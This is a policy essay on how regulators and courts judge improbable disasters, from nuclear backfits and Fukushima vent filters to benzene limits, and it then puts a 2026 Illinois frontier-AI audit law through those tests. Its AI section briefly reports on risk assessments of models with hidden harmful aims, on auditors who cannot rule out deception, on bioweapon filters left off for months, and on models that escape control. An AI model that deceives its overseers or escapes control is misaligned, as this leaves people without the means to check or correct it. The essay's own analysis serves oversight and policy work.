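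An agency may still be tempted to work out the break-even probability, p*, and then choose a probability just above it. It could guard against this by collecting expert estimates before anyone calculates p*. Carpenter and colleagues similarly recommend separating the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters who price them.

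## How regulators and courts have judged improbable disasters

Regulators have made such decisions for decades, usually without a probability that both sides accepted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has one of the longest records. Since the 1980s it has had to decide whether the small chance of a meltdown justifies expensive changes to plants it has already approved.

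### Changing a reactor after approval

The NRC calls such a change a backfit. In the mid-1980s, GAO, Congress's auditor, found that people disagreed even about what counted as a backfit. It concluded that companies should have to comply only if a designated official had documented that the change would substantially increase protection.

The NRC adopted a similar rule in 1985, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down two years later. According to ELR's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the rule improperly allowed the agency to consider economic costs. The Atomic Energy Act requires adequate protection of the public, and the agency could not reduce that protection to save money. In 1988 the NRC rewrote the rule to separate measures needed for adequate protection from those that go beyond it, and the court upheld the new version.

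The current text of eCFR's *Backfitting* requires the NRC to order any change necessary for adequate protection. Cost can affect only the choice between adequate methods. The NRC can also require changes that bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements without justifying their cost. Any other backfit must provide a "substantial increase" in overall protection that justifies its direct and indirect costs. The NRC considers factors such as the risk of a radioactive release, workers' exposure, the cost of shutting the plant down during the work, and the danger of making the plant more complicated to run, but the rule does not assign them weights.

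Whether a safety measure counts as adequate or extra protection can therefore matter more than the cost-benefit calculation. The NRC decides what adequate protection requires and can change that decision without a cost test. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, it ordered more reliable vents at 31 American reactors similar in design to Fukushima's. It treated the vents as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that they were worth their cost.

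For changes beyond adequate protection, the NRC puts a dollar value on avoided radiation exposure. It measures exposure in person-rems. One person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. In 1995 the agency valued avoiding one person-rem at $2,000, which it calculated by multiplying $3 million per death by a 7-in-10,000 risk of fatal cancer per rem and rounding the result. Its newer guidance uses $9 million and 5.8 in 10,000, which gives about $5,200.

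Suppose a meltdown would expose a million people to an average of one rem each. That would cause about 580 deaths, a harm the NRC would value at $5.2 billion. If the meltdown has a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $52,000 a year, or about $1 million over twenty years. Radiation dose alone would not justify a $15 million safeguard, even one that removed the whole risk. The NRC also counts property damage and the cost of moving people, which can be much larger.

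### Filters after Fukushima

When fuel melts in a reactor like those at Fukushima, steam and hydrogen build up inside the containment, the structure meant to hold radioactive material in. Operators may have to open a vent to keep the containment from bursting, which also releases radioactive material. A filter on the vent would catch much of it.

NRC slides list four options that the agency's staff gave the commissioners in November 2012. The commissioners could keep the reliable vents they had already ordered, require vents that would work during a meltdown, add filters to those vents, or develop a broader strategy for confining radioactive material, which needed more research. The staff recommended filters as a "cost-justified substantial safety enhancement".

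According to the trade magazine POWER, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put the cost of filtered vents at up to $15 million, while other estimates were $30 million or more. The NRC's staff conceded that the quantifiable costs and benefits "would not, by themselves, demonstrate that the benefits exceed the associated costs", as quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*.

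A rough calculation shows why. The table gives the loss that a filter would have to prevent in each meltdown to be worth its price, for different meltdown probabilities, assuming the reactor has 25 years left to run. The lowest probability is about what official risk models gave for these plants. The highest is based on the world's record up to 2011, which was five core meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years of operation.

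| Yearly chance of a meltdown | Chance over 25 years | Loss a $15 million filter must prevent | Loss a $30 million filter must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.05% | $30 billion | $60 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| 1 in 2,900 | 0.86% | $1.7 billion | $3.5 billion |

In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of compensation and decontamination after Fukushima at 13.5 trillion yen, then roughly $120 billion, or $40 billion for each melted reactor. To justify its cost, a $15 million filter would have to prevent three-quarters of a loss that size at the models' accident probability, but less than a twentieth at the historical rate. The historical rate is crude because it rests on three accidents, one of them in a Soviet design that no American company ever used. But the models' estimates also depend on how complete their lists of possible failures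 are.

The staff relied on that weakness to argue for defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent barriers so that an error about one does not lead to a release. The containment was a weak barrier in these reactors, and estimates of what happens in a severe accident were uncertain. Part of the benefit of a filter is that it works even when those estimates are wrong.

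The argument is sensible, but it has no natural limit, because another barrier always adds some depth. The staff had no way to show that this one added enough to be worth $15 million. The commissioners evidently noticed the problem, and they asked the staff for a list of earlier cases that identified where NRC analysts had used qualitative factors to justify a change that might not be worth its cost based on the numbers alone.

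There was also a practical objection to filters, which do nothing if the vents stay shut. Doug True, an engineering consultant, told Nuclear Insight in remarks quoted by POWER that he thought the major problem at Fukushima had been getting the vents open. The NRC's expert advisory committee preferred the broader confinement strategy. Pilgrim Watch, a local campaign group that supported filters, called that strategy a "do nothing now" option.

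In March 2013, a majority of the commissioners rejected the staff's recommendation and ordered the vents without filters, according to the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear (2014). They had the staff keep studying filtering but ended that work in August 2015 without requiring filtering. By then the staff had estimated that the cancer risk to people living near the plants was far below the NRC's safety goal, so even a perfect filter could hardly count as a substantial increase in protection.

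That safety goal measures the risk to an individual. If everyone leaves in time, few people die of cancer, and the goal is easily met even if a region stays empty for decades. Most of the loss at Fukushima came from land being left empty. The commissioners may still have been right to prefer working vents to filtered ones, but a test based on individual health was a poor way to decide whether to protect land.

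Later events cannot settle the matter, because the 31 reactors have run for at most about 400 reactor-years since the 2013 decision. If the risk of a meltdown was 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year, the chance of one by now was less than 1 per cent. Even at 1 in 2,900, it was only about 13 per cent.

### Stricter tests for new requirements

The backfit rule's text has barely changed since 1988. Its latest amendment, recorded in the Federal Register's *Miscellaneous Corrections* (2024), fixed a typing error. In May 2025, President Trump directed the NRC in Executive Order 14300 to revise its regulations wholesale. The order called for "stringent thresholds" before the agency could demand design changes during construction, and for safety assessments that focus on "credible, realistic risks".

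The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the rule would stop the agency from changing an approved design merely to make reactors more alike. It would also use data-backed thresholds to separate possible accidents that a plant must be designed to withstand from those beyond that requirement, which would get lighter treatment.

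A probability threshold like this is quicker to apply than a cost-benefit analysis, and it stops people from demanding protection against anything they can imagine. But it treats two equally likely accidents alike, even if one would kill ten people and the other ten thousand. It also depends on estimates that are least reliable for the rarest events.

The NRC estimated that its proposal would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion, or $802 million at a 7 per cent discount rate. It also cited regulatory efficiency as a qualitative benefit. In 2013, qualitative factors had not been enough to secure a filter requirement. The comparison is not exact, because here they supplement a large quantified saving, but unquantified effects can be used to support loosening a rule as well as tightening one.

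*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the NRC proposed to update how it sets new or revised requirements for existing plants, which is the subject of the backfit rule. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), kept by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an industry policy group, lists what appears to be the same proposal as becoming final at the end of March 2027. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) counted 27 rulemakings under the order and questioned whether the NRC had evaluated their cumulative effect on safety. If the agency examined each change separately, it could find each added risk negligible without ever assessing the combined risk.

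### Driving licences and terrorist attacks

Terrorism is harder to analyse than reactor accidents because attackers choose when and where to strike. All but one of the hijackers of 11 September 2001 had obtained some form of American identification, some by fraud. In 2005 Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which set minimum security standards for the state driving licences that people show to board aircraft. When the Department of Homeland Security proposed detailed rules in 2007, it estimated they would cost about $23 billion over ten years.

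The department calculated how much the rules would have to reduce the yearly probability of an attack on the scale of those in 2001 for the rules' benefits to equal their costs. It did not estimate how many attacks the rules would prevent.

| Losses counted | Size of loss | Required cut in yearly probability | Equivalent to preventing one attack every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate losses only | $63.9 billion | 3.6 percentage points | 28 years |
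| Immediate and longer-term losses | $374.7 billion | 0.61 percentage points | 160 years |

A rule can lower a probability by 3.6 percentage points only if that probability is at least 3.6 per cent to start with, so the rule is harder to justify than these two modest figures suggest. If better licences would stop one attack in ten, the yearly chance of an attack on that scale would have to be 36 per cent for the rule to break even on immediate losses, or about 6 per cent if longer-term losses count. The department never estimated the chance of an attack without the rule, so readers could not tell whether the rule came close to breaking even.

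Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette, researchers at the RAND Corporation, showed in 2008 how an analyst could fill the gap. They studied a related Homeland Security rule that required travellers to show passports or similar documents at the land borders with Canada and Mexico. Using a commercial model built for insurers, they estimated the expected loss from terrorism in the United States at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. Given that estimate, the rule would have to reduce total terrorism risk by 7 to 13 per cent to be worth its cost.

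That result is much more useful, because an official can ask whether checking documents at land crossings could plausibly stop one attack in ten, and will probably doubt it. The model's probabilities came largely from experts' judgments about terrorists' intentions and abilities, so no single one deserves much trust, but anyone who disagrees can substitute another figure. Still, the method tends to make security rules look more effective than they are, because an attacker who cannot get a driving licence may choose a target that doesn't require one.

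The break-even exercise may still have helped show how much the cost mattered. In its final rule of January 2008, the department cut the estimated cost to $9.9 billion, largely by giving states more time and flexibility. This cut the reduction in risk needed to break even by more than half. The department then postponed enforcement at airports until May 2025. No attack on the scale of 2001 happened in those seventeen years, but this is weak evidence that the rule was unnecessary. Even if the rule would have prevented one attack every 28 years on average, there was a better than even chance of seeing none in seventeen years without it.

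### Black holes in court

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together. They feared it might create a black hole or some other exotic object that would destroy the Earth. Wagner had already sued unsuccessfully over a smaller collider in New York.

A judge deciding whether to stop an activity before trial normally weighs the harm to each side and the plaintiff's chance of winning. This balancing breaks down when one possible harm is the end of the world, because almost any probability of it seems to outweigh delaying physics research by a few years. Judge Helen Gillmor did not have to weigh these harms in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), a suit over the Large Hadron Collider. She dismissed the case because the plaintiffs relied on a law requiring environmental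 studies of major federal actions, and the United States did not control the collider and had contributed $531 million, less than a tenth of its cost. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2010, reasoning that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Walter Wagner, one of the plaintiffs, to sue.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closer to the substance that year, when it rejected a German citizen's complaint. It held that she had to explain how the experiments could conceivably cause the disaster, even if the feared damage was the destruction of the Earth, and that a general distrust of physical theory was not enough. This requirement is a workable answer to anyone who multiplies a vast loss by an invented probability. But with a new technology, the people best able to explain how it could cause a disaster may all work for its developers.

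In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asked what a court should have done if it had reached the merits. He observed that the physicists had kept their conclusion but changed their reasons. In 1999 they argued that colliders were far too weak to make black holes. After new theories suggested that the Geneva collider might make one every second, they argued that it would evaporate at once, an effect nobody had observed. By 2008 they relied mainly on the survival of white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to have trapped any black holes made by cosmic rays.

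Johnson thought a judge who could not check the physics could still examine the people and methods behind it. The judge could look for signs that the underlying theory might be wrong, that the calculations contained mistakes, that the experts shared an unquestioned assumption, or that they had something to gain. Four of the five people who wrote the 2008 safety assessment worked at CERN, the laboratory that built the collider. Working there does not make them wrong, and outside physicists reviewed their work, but in most lawsuits a judge would consider a witness's interest in the result.

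Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put a related point into arithmetic in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If a safety report gives a probability of disaster, the report itself might be mistaken. The true probability is then

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the report is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion. If 1 in 1,000 such reports contains a serious error, and the chance of disaster given an error is 1 in 10,000, the total chance is about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure. When the reported probability is very small, the actual risk depends mostly on how reliable the argument is. Several independent arguments for the same conclusion help, because all of them would have to fail. The physicists' changing reasons could therefore also be reassuring, since the cosmic-ray evidence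 did not depend on black holes evaporating.

The collider has run since 2009 without incident, so the physicists appear to have been right. But the courts would have reached the same outcome if the physicists had been wrong, because they did not examine the risk.

When judges do review an agency's estimate of a rare accident, they usually defer to it. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the NRC's use of a single generic study of severe accidents when it renews reactor licences (Patel, 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*). *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an article by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that the agency had declined to spend more resources studying how climate change might contribute to such accidents. The judges held that they had to accept that choice if it fell within a "broad zone of reasonableness", a standard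 that protects careless estimates about as well as careful ones.

### Benzene and "significant risk"

Benzene, a chemical found in petrol and used to make plastics, causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the legal limit from 10 parts per million to 1. It estimated that companies would spend $266 million on equipment, about $200 million in the first year on monitoring and similar work, and $34 million a year after that. It did not estimate how many deaths the change would prevent. Its policy was to set the lowest feasible limit for any substance that caused cancer, reasoning that no exposure was known to be safe.

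The Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new limit on benzene exposure by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), but the justices in the majority disagreed about why. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of them, concluded that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the existing level more likely than not posed a "significant risk."

Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. A 1-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, while a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, but neither example includes the number of people exposed. If 330 million Americans each drank one such glass of water a day, about 120 would die every year.

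To show a significant risk, OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the Court held that once OSHA had shown a significant risk from a toxic substance, it did not have to show that the benefits of a limit justified the costs. The limit only had to be feasible.

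In 1987 OSHA estimated that 45 years' exposure at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's example, and it adopted the same limit of 1 part per million. The demand for numbers had produced a better-supported rule but had delayed it by nine years. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposures during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths.

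In 1989 OSHA tried to work quickly by updating its exposure limits for 428 substances in a single rule. A federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992, partly because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance.

In the Benzene case, the agency at least had a record of workers who had fallen ill. A regulator facing a disaster that has never happened would have no such record, and might lose under Stevens's test simply because it bears the burden of proof. Cautious assumptions would help the regulator only if a judge accepted expert models as evidence of the risk itself.

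### Gross disproportion in Britain

British law puts the burden of proof on the party that owes the safety duty. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a miner died when the unsupported side of an underground road collapsed. The Board had to secure its roads unless this was not "reasonably practicable", and it cited the expense of supporting every road in its mines. The Court of Appeal found for the miner's widow because the Board had to consider the particular road and had not shown that supporting it was impracticable.

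Lord Justice Asquith said the test compares the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. An employer may omit a safeguard only if it shows a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Like *Pike*'s "clearly excessive", this standard favours the side that wants the protection. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applies the "reasonably practicable" test to employers generally, and an employer accused of breaking it has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

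The word "gross" has no fixed value, but the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has suggested ratios of costs to benefits. In evidence to the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it proposed that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it proposed a ratio of two where the risk was low and ten where it was high.

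HSE's guidance works through an example of a chemical plant with 25 years left to run and a 1-in-100,000 chance of exploding each year. The example uses money values from the early 2000s.

| Result of an explosion | Number of people | Value for each | Expected loss over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
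| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | about £9,300 |

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject any safeguard that cost more than £9,300. Because an explosion would hurt so many people at once, HSE allowed for costs of up to ten times the benefit, so the company might have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. In effect, this ratio cuts the break-even probability to a tenth. If the same ratio were applied to the American filters, at the models' probability a $15 million filter would have to prevent a loss of $3 billion instead of $30 billion, which it might well do.

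The ratio of ten is a crude allowance for the chance that an estimate is too low and for the public's particular dread of large accidents. It can be criticised as arbitrary, but it is published, so companies can plan around it. It also limits how much fear of a disaster can add to the required spending, since £93,000 is still a small sum for a chemical plant. For the largest risks, HSE adds a ceiling, and has suggested that a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

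American nuclear law has a similar standard, which requires operators to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limits. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing it with fixed numerical thresholds. POWER reported that NRC officials thought the standard had led to excessive caution and open-ended, subjective demands at very low doses. A fixed threshold would be more predictable, but an operator just below it would no longer have to take cheap steps to lower doses further. The senators who wrote to the NRC in September singled out this change as a concern.

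Deaths of employees at work in Britain fell from 651 in 1974 to fewer than 150 a year recently. Part of the fall reflects the decline of mining and heavy industry, so it is hard to say how much the legal test contributed. The figures are also much better evidence about ordinary accidents than about disasters.

The Buncefield explosion better shows how the test handles a rare event. In December 2005 a storage tank at a fuel depot north of London overflowed after a gauge stuck and a safety switch failed. A cloud of petrol vapour formed and exploded, injuring 43 people and causing about £1 billion of damage. Planners had treated a large fire as the worst credible accident at such a depot, and had not expected an explosion of that force. A ratio of ten, or even a thousand, could not have helped because nobody had weighed the risk of such an explosion.

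## One AI safety duty put through each test

From 2028, Illinois will require the companies that train the most capable AI models to hire an independent auditor every year, who can look for dangers the company has overlooked. The requirement is in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Act otherwise closely follows the laws of California and New York, neither of which requires an audit.

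### What Illinois requires

The audit applies only to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, but they do not need an auditor.

Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it protects the model from theft and how it manages the risks of using the model internally. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The audit need not cover the Act's rules on reporting incidents or protecting whistleblowers, which are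 in other sections. Illinois lets companies choose their own safeguards, so an auditor could approve a company that followed a weak framework.

Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the company can forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. No provision requires a company to hold back a model until the auditor has finished.

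Some developers had already promised part of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored their published commitments. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, had promised annual external audits. Anthropic had promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not committed to an independent audit. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a voluntary assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which published the results as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

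### One set of inputs

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away, so any cost estimate is an assumption. Suppose the auditors work 5,000 hours at $500 an hour, the company's staff spend 5,000 hours at $300 an hour helping them, and secure rooms and redaction cost another $1 million. Each company's audit would then cost $5 million a year, for a total of $50 million if the duty covers ten companies. At that price, a company could save money by skipping the audit and paying the penalty, unless the Attorney General counted several violations.

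If half of the companies would have bought an equivalent audit anyway, the law's cost would be $25 million. The law would also remove only half as much risk, so the break-even probability would stay the same.

The smaller of the two losses is the minimum harm in the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is the same in Illinois as in California's SB 53. A model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. Fifty deaths at $13 million each come to $650 million, so $1 billion is a reasonable figure for the smaller loss. The larger loss is a million deaths, or $13 trillion at the same value per death.

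The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a lapse that lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. If a lapse that long began on a random day and an auditor who could spot it came once a year, it would last about six months on average. If half of all the risk comes from lapses and auditors can spot half of them, annual audits would remove about 11 per cent of the risk.

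Those proportions are guesses, so 10 per cent can serve as a middle estimate between 1 and 30. The true figure could be low because few people know how to do the work. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, *Chicago Tribune*, 2026) argued that the Act describes a profession that does not exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out four levels of assurance and placed the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. It judged the top two levels not yet feasible, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception. It also warned that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes. The figure could instead be high because a company that expects an auditor may be more careful all year.

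### How likely is a catastrophe?

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* states its main conclusions in words. The report rates it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning harmful aims that they would pursue in many situations. According to The Next Web, the company's overall rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment rose from "very low" in February to "low".

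In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating. They thought it was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing.

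METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Other critics reject such estimates altogether. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimating the probability of a disaster from highly advanced AI is meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

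METR's dispute with Anthropic is therefore mostly about how well the evidence supports the rating. A rating such as "low" is also hard to use in a calculation, because one reader might take it to mean a 1 in 100 chance per year and another 1 in 100,000.

### Break-even, as OIRA would calculate it

The table gives the yearly probability of a disaster, across all ten companies, at which $50 million of audits would be worth their cost.

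| Share of risk removed | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $13 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Five disasters a year | 1 in 2,600 |
| 10% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 78,000 |

An official who counted only the floor would probably reject the audits, since even in the best case they would be worth their cost only if there were a disaster every six years. An official who counted the larger loss would accept them if the yearly chance of a disaster were 1 in 100, whichever row was right, and reject them if it were 1 in 100,000. Adding the two losses would change little, since a 1-in-20 yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster would contribute only $5 million to the benefits.

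An agency following Circular A-4 would also have to compare stricter and looser options. The results depend on how often audits occur, under the same assumptions about lapses.

| Frequency | Yearly cost | Length of an eleven-month lapse that auditors can spot | Share of risk removed | Break-even for the added cost, at $13 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | $0 | 11 months | 0% | |
| Every two years | $25 million | 8.5 months | 5.7% | 1 in 30,000 |
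| Every year | $50 million | 6 months | 11.5% | 1 in 30,000 |
| Every six months | $100 million | 3 months | 18.2% | 1 in 17,000 |

Moving from an audit every two years to one every year costs a second $25 million and adds as much safety as the first $25 million. Moving to one every six months costs another $50 million and adds less safety per dollar, because the first visit in a year has often already ended the lapse by the time of the second. On these figures, an official who favoured an audit every two years would have just as much reason to favour one every year, but an official who wanted one every six months would need a probability almost twice as high.

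In this calculation, the agency has to explain its choice but does not have to prove its opponents wrong. The result depends almost entirely on whether the agency includes a loss that no one has observed.

### Resources and information

In disability law, a judge compares the cost with the payer's resources. A $5 million audit would cost the smallest company that Illinois covers just under 1 per cent of its revenue. The Treasury failed to show that spending about 5 per cent of its currency budget was an undue burden, and the same share of this company's revenue would be about $25 million. Illinois also counts the revenue of affiliates, much as a judge in a disability case considers the parent company.

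Under a pure resource test, the company would have to prove hardship, and the outcome would depend largely on its accounts. Revenue could be misleading, because a developer that takes in $500 million may spend far more than that on training models. The size of the disaster the audit is meant to prevent would make no difference. If the company could afford the audit, the requirement would stand even if the audit removed no risk.

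In discovery, a judge compares the cost with the value of the information. Suppose one audit in ten leads a company to fix something serious. Ten audits cost $50 million, so each fix has to be worth at least that much. The fix would have to cut the company's yearly chance of causing a disaster by about 1 in 260,000 if the disaster would kill a million people, or by five percentage points if it would cause a $1 billion loss.

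A judge who doubted that audits would find anything could order a sample of them first, as Judge Scheindlin did with UBS's backup tapes. METR's reviews are the closest thing to such a sample. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating for the risk from automated research, and expected the company to revise its public report. This shows that an outside reviewer can change what a company publishes, but not that the reviewer made any model safer. The sample is also biased because the companies agreed to take part, and one with something to hide had reason to decline.

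A discovery judge would probably allow the audit, perhaps starting with two or three companies. The result would depend mainly on how likely an audit is to change a decision, and both sides would have to supply evidence about that. The state would explain what it expected to learn, and the companies would have to support their cost figures.

### A charge of unfairness

The FTC could also charge a company with unfairness for releasing a model without an outside check. Nobody can reasonably avoid a released pathogen, and the victims would not need to have used the model, since the people who lost money in the *Neovi* cheque case were not the company's customers either. As in the Rite Aid case, the only benefit to weigh against the harm is the money saved by skipping the precaution, here $5 million.

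The Commission would still have trouble showing that the injury is both likely enough to meet the statute and large enough to justify the audit. Suppose the ten companies together have a 1-in-5 yearly chance of causing a $1 billion disaster. Removing a tenth of that risk is worth $20 million, or $2 million per company, which is less than the audit costs. If they instead have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a million deaths, the same reduction is worth $130 million per company, or 26 times the audit's cost. But few judges would call a 1-in-1,000 chance "likely", as Section 5 requires.

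The Commission could win on the larger loss only if a court accepted its commissioners' view in *LabMD* that a grave enough injury can be "likely" even at a low probability. The Commission would also have to prove that an audit would have removed the risk. Its burden of proof would therefore probably decide the case. A company that had knowingly left its filters off for months would be a much easier target, because the Commission could point to a specific failure instead of a missing inspection.

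### Interstate commerce, and burden alone

A *Pike* challenge to the Illinois audit would probably fail at the first step, because the audit raises sellers' costs but still lets them sell every model to every customer.

If a judge did weigh the costs and benefits, only the benefits within Illinois would count. The state has about 3.7 per cent of the US population, so if a disaster killed a million Americans evenly across the country, about 37,000 of them would be in Illinois, a loss of about $480 billion. At a 10 per cent reduction in risk, the break-even probability of a disaster rises from 1 in 26,000 to about 1 in 1,000. But the company has to show that the burden clearly exceeds the benefit. If a law costing $2 for every $1 of benefit can survive, the company would have to prove that the probability was below about 1 in 2,000. That would be very hard, so Illinois would probably win even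 if its own estimate was weak.

If a judge read "undue burden" in the March framework as excluding benefits, the judge would ignore the probability, the size of the loss and the share of risk removed. An audit that prevented a million deaths would then be as burdensome as an equally expensive one that prevented none. One judge might think 1 per cent of revenue was light, while another might find any cost undue because California and New York manage without requiring an audit. Malackowski and Malackowski note that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Act, which would make it harder to describe the audit as crushing, although large companies sometimes welcome a cost that falls more heavily on their rivals.

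Without a comparator, nobody could say what evidence would be enough, so whichever side had the burden of proof would be at a serious disadvantage. Congress could avoid the question by displacing the audit outright, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### Changing one thing at a time

The table shows how each test might come out if Illinois had written the duty differently or another state had added its own. The break-even row uses the $13 trillion loss.

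| Test | As enacted | Developer with $20 million in revenue | Second state requires a separate audit | Release must wait three months for the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Survives (1% of revenue) | Fails (25%) | Survives (2%) | Depends on lost sales |
| Information | Survives, perhaps after a sample | Narrower audit | Second audit mostly repeats the first | Fails if the audit can proceed without the delay |
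| Unfairness, as a charge against skipping the duty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Break-even probability | 1 in 26,000 | Unchanged if the model is equally dangerous | 1 in 5,200 for the second audit | 1 in 130 |
| *Pike* | Survives | Survives unless companies leave the state | Second law is vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Burden alone | Unpredictable | Probably fails | Probably fails | Almost certainly fails |

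#### A small developer

Illinois exempts small companies, but this column assumes it does not. The audit would be a heavy burden for a developer with $20 million in revenue, though its model might be as dangerous as a large company's. The revenue threshold therefore makes sense under a resource test but leaves a gap under a break-even test. If a developer that small can pay for 10^26 calculations, it has probably raised far more money than it earns, and a judge could consider that too. Since the public gets most of the benefit, a state could close the gap by paying for small developers' audits.

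#### A conflicting audit

Suppose a second state accepted only auditors it had licensed and did not let them rely on another state's findings. Each company would pay for two audits. If the second audit raised the share of risk removed from 10 to 12 per cent, it would cost $50 million to remove another 2 per cent, so the disaster would have to be five times as likely to justify the second audit as to justify the first.

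Illinois will accept compliance with equivalent federal rules if they include outside audits, but its Act has no matching provision for other states' audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) places the Act in an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine sees the three states converging on a common model. Audit rules do not conflict yet because only Illinois requires an audit, and it has barred its own cities from adding rules. If a second state's audit rules did conflict with those of Illinois, a company would have its best *Pike* argument against the second state, whose residents would already get most of the protection from the Illinois audit.

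#### Holding back a release

The largest change comes from delay. Suppose each company releases one major model a year, each worth $4 billion a year more to its users than the model it replaces, and the audit delays each release by three months. Users would lose $1 billion per model, or $10 billion a year in total, which is 200 times the cost of the audits.

The break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 130. If waiting tripled the share of risk removed, because auditors could catch faults before anyone outside the company used the model, the break-even probability would be about 1 in 390. For a $1 billion loss, the wait would not be justified at any probability.

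Tripling the share is also optimistic for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. Anthropic considers such harm less likely to come from customers' use than from its own internal use, which would continue while the release was delayed. A delay would do more to reduce the risk from customers who wanted help making a weapon.

### When nobody can prove the risk

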